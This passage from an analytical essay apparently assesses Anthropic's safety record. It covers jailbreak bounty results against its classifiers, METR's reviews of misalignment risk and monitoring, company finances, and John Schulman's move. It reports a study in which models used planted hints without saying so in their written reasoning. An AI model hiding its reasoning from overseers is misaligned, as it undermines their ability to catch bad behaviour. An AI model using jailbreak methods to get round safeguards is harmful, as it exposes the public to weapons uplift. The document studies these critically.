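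| Public test, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline |
| Older design, guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | One |
| Cheap first check, with a stronger classifier for suspicious chats | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Version that also reads Claude's internal activity | Over 1,700 hours | None |

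The last system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, while the practical version of early 2025 had a 0.38 per cent increase in refusals. It also used about a fortieth as much compute as the classifier in the fourth row. Anthropic has clearly made the safeguard far more efficient and less annoying. The evidence that it is also harder to break is good but more limited, because it rests on a handful of successful attacks.

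### What surviving an attack is worth

If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate of one per 570 hours of work, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 1,700 hours passing without one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the latest test therefore rules out only higher rates. Ten people working full time would work 570 hours in about a week and a half.

Real attackers don't succeed at a steady rate, either, because their skill varies widely. The best evidence is the fifth row of the table. The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak in that system, but Cunningham and colleagues noted that experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result alone would have made the system seem more secure than it was.

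A partial failure may matter less than it seems. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a weapon that takes many steps to make, and assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer for each step 60 per cent of the time, as the most successful participant did. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledged was a simplification. The protection could be much weaker against an attacker who can find most of the steps in a textbook and needs the AI model for only a few.

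Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two kinds of jailbreak. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one and to 49 per cent under the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggested attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

The bounties are decent evidence that breaking the classifiers takes skilled people many hours, which gives Anthropic time to notice and respond. They are weak evidence about questions outside the test, or about a well-funded group for which $25,000 is a trivial sum. They also don't show that a safeguard is always in place. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary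 for security specialists.

### Employees who could not speak

Employees can know things about a company that outsiders would not find by reading its prompts or attacking its classifiers. In July 2024 critics revealed that Anthropic had asked some departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the terms had been standard in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that people were free to say they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". One former employee disputed the word "unclear", saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed, and another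 critic called McCandlish's wording a lie. Anthropic then said it had not meant to deny offering confidential agreements. Defenders noted that such clauses are common in severance deals and that, unlike at OpenAI, nobody stood to lose shares they had already earned. That makes the clauses more forgivable, but McCandlish's first reply was still misleading about the secrecy, whether or not he knew it. The same month, Anthropic was asking California to narrow the whistleblower protections in SB 1047.

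### METR's review of the 2026 risk report

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing long reports on the dangers of its own models and having outsiders review them. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that its models might pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

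Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a member of the public who read all 186 pages carefully could still have come away with too favourable a view.

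METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

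## Claude Enterprise, the Anthology Fund and John Schulman

Anthropic pays for its safety research by selling products and raising money from investors, and it has long argued that this commercial growth helps make AI safe. Its reasoning is that safety research requires frontier models, which take capital to build, and that raising capital requires customers because investors want a return. It also argues that a company at the frontier attracts researchers who want to study the most capable models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but said that a very cautious laboratory would end up studying systems far behind the frontier.

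The bug bounty supports the first step fairly well. Anthropic found that its prototype classifiers refused too many requests by testing them on Claude.ai traffic, which a laboratory without users would not have had. But METR evaluates frontier models without building any, and many safety researchers can do their work with access to a frontier model without owning one. The drawback is that the owner decides how much they can see and publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

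### What Claude Enterprise sold

Anthropic launched Claude Enterprise on 4 September 2024, a year after OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Its main technical attraction was a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 500,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 on Anthropic's other plans and 128,000 for ChatGPT Enterprise. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Enterprise* (2024), this was enough for hundreds of sales transcripts, a medium-sized codebase or "dozens of 100+ page documents". The last figure was generous, because 500,000 tokens is about 375,000 words at three quarters of a word per token. That is twelve or thirteen 100-page documents with 300 words on a page.

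A larger window is useful when the answer depends on information in many files. A programmer who asks why a function fails may need Claude to read every file that uses it. With a smaller window, someone has to choose which files to include and may leave out the one with the mistake. Anthropic also offered early customers a trial version of a link to GitHub, where many companies store their code, so engineers could load a whole project without copying it by hand.

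The other features were mostly for IT departments. Single sign-on let employees use their company login for Claude, so a firm could cut off their access on the day they left. Role-based permissions let the firm decide who could manage the workspace and its information. Anthropic promised that within weeks of the launch it would add audit logs, which record what happens in the system, and automatic creation and removal of accounts.

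Anthropic also promised not to train Claude on customers' conversations and content. Large firms had good reason to want this. Samsung had banned its staff from using chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. GitLab, a software company and early customer, praised Claude for keeping its intellectual property private. Midjourney, an image-generation company and another early customer, used Claude to summarise research papers, answer questions about user feedback and revise its moderation policies.

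ChatGPT Enterprise already had single sign-on and a similar promise not to train on customer data, so Anthropic was partly catching up. These features protected customers' secrets, but Claude Enterprise could help protect the public from the catastrophes in SB 1047 only through the revenue it brought in.

### Revenue up to 2026

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier.

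| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | 15% |

The first-quarter dollar figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

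The company's net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. But the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose with the company's. That loss is a poor measure of whether what customers pay covers the cost of running Claude.

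Businesses drove much of the growth. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that more than 1,900 customers had each generated at least $1 million over twelve months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each.

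Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. Claude Enterprise was part of that focus, but probably not the main source of revenue. Franzen reported that 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from charges based on how much customers used the models. Most of the growth therefore came from heavy use, and a company can use Claude heavily through its own software without buying Claude Enterprise.

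The case that customers help fund frontier models looks much stronger in 2026 than it did at the launch. Revenue covered only about a third of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it covered about 96 per cent of them, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure. Customers' spending also helped persuade investors to fund future expenses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

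This does not show how much of the money went to safety research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, slightly more than it spent on all personnel.

### The Anthology Fund

Anthropic had also looked for future customers among start-ups. On 17 July 2024 it announced the Anthology Fund with Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that had already invested in Anthropic. Menlo provided all of the fund's $100 million and offered start-ups investments of $100,000 or more. Anthropic gave each start-up $25,000 in credits for its models and access to its products and research, but took no stake in the companies.

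The fund looked for start-ups in five areas: AI infrastructure, new uses in fields such as healthcare and education, consumer products, tools for trust and safety, and applications with large benefits for society. Only the trust and safety tools had an obvious link to Anthropic's safety mission. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, emphasised products that improve human abilities and productivity.

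A start-up that uses up its free credits could buy more access to Claude with the money Menlo invested in it. Anthropic would record the payment as revenue, and higher revenue would make Menlo's existing stake in Anthropic more valuable.

If start-ups spend $1 million of Menlo's money on Claude each year, and the market values Anthropic at 30 times its annual revenue, Anthropic's value rises by $30 million. (A value of $2 trillion would be about 29 times revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.) A 1 per cent stake would gain $300,000, less than a third of what Menlo had paid out. Menlo would have to own at least a thirtieth of Anthropic to recover even one year's spending, so it still needs most of its start-ups to find real customers.

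The fund was too small to matter much to Anthropic's accounts. Even if start-ups had spent the entire $100 million on Claude, it would have equalled about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The fund was more useful for getting young companies to build on Claude before they chose a rival's model.

Menlo and Anthropic named the first 18 start-ups in December 2024. In April 2025 Menlo led a $50 million investment in Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, and Anthropic also invested. Goodfire is the best example of how this kind of partnership could directly serve safety research.

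Menlo also publishes surveys of the AI market. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, and OpenAI 27 per cent. Menlo profits if people believe this, so the figures in Anthropic's filing are better evidence of its success with businesses.

Amazon has the same kind of circular relationship with Anthropic, on a much larger scale. It invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells Claude through its cloud marketplace. These ties are partly why Samin suspected Amazon of influencing the SB 1047 letters. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users.

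### Bills that outlast customers

A company with many customers and suppliers has more to lose from caution. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Over the first nine months, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic found these customers and disclosed the estimate, but stricter checks at the start would have reduced its sales.

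Anthropic's contracts for computing power create a bigger conflict. By November 2026 it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion was due within twelve months, according to Associated Press. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Yet many of its customers have made no long-term commitment and can leave.

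This makes it harder to keep a promise like the one in the first Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but customers would start moving to rivals' newer ones, and Anthropic would still have to pay for computers it wasn't using.

Anthropic could survive this for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its record IPO on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, they would cover more than three years of commitments at $70 billion a year without any revenue, though Anthropic would also have to pay its staff. But more than $800 billion falls due after the first year, so a long pause will become harder to afford if the annual bills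 grow.

Public shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic would still face pressure from suppliers, who can demand payment, and customers, who can leave.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was claiming a grand mission in the filing while trying to look like an ordinary business. By his account, it would not slow the development of frontier AI unless the whole industry did. He also said that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, and that it told investors it would lose to rivals without this. He accused the company of playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1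 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't infer much from the warning or its brevity about what Anthropic would give up for safety.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence, because it put business at risk. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Anthropic was evidently willing to give up something for its principles, but keeping two limits on how one customer uses Claude is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a new model for every customer.

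### John Schulman's five months

John Schulman's move to Anthropic in August 2024 seemed to confirm that a company at the frontier attracts safety researchers. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 after doctoral research at Berkeley on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. In 2017 he and his colleagues introduced proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each round of training can change a model's behaviour, to make learning more stable. OpenAI later used the technique to train its chatbots on human judgements of their answers.

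Schulman played a key role in building ChatGPT and co-led the team that refined new models before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). He was also head of alignment science, the research into making models behave as their developers intend. He said he was leaving OpenAI to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. At Anthropic, he hoped to do research alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most.

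Many people viewed Schulman's move in light of OpenAI's troubles in May. The company had set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind", and he joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI then put Schulman on a new safety and security committee.

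Schulman wrote that he was not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research, that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it, and that his decision was personal. Nobody has produced evidence that he was insincere, though a departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, and Leike had described a very different company three months earlier. It makes sense to treat Schulman's move as a change of job rather than a protest like Leike's.

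Schulman then left Anthropic after about five months. Citing two unnamed sources, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* in February 2025 that he was going to a new company run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. His reasons were unclear. The company soon announced itself as Thinking Machines Lab, with Schulman as chief scientist, a post he still held in early 2026.

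He did leave some published work behind. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) lists both him and Leike as authors. The researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions, then checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour could therefore miss a lot of it. This was useful safety research on capable models, as we would expect from Anthropic's argument, but outsiders could have done part of it because anyone can download R1.

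Schulman's short stay can't show much about Anthropic. His arrival is weak evidence that the company's frontier models attracted him, because OpenAI had frontier models too. He said the people attracted him, and Leike was one of them. His departure is equally weak evidence against Anthropic, though he left for a start-up that had not yet announced a name or a product, so access to a frontier model evidently wasn't enough to keep him.

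Figures on how many safety researchers Anthropic hires and how long they stay would be more informative. The company had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. It warned investors that morale could fall and people could leave if staff felt it was not living up to its safety values.

Growth may also change who applies. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Dario Amodei has worried that AI workers put money before the mission. Anthropic has been asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, though candidates can probably guess which answer the company wants.
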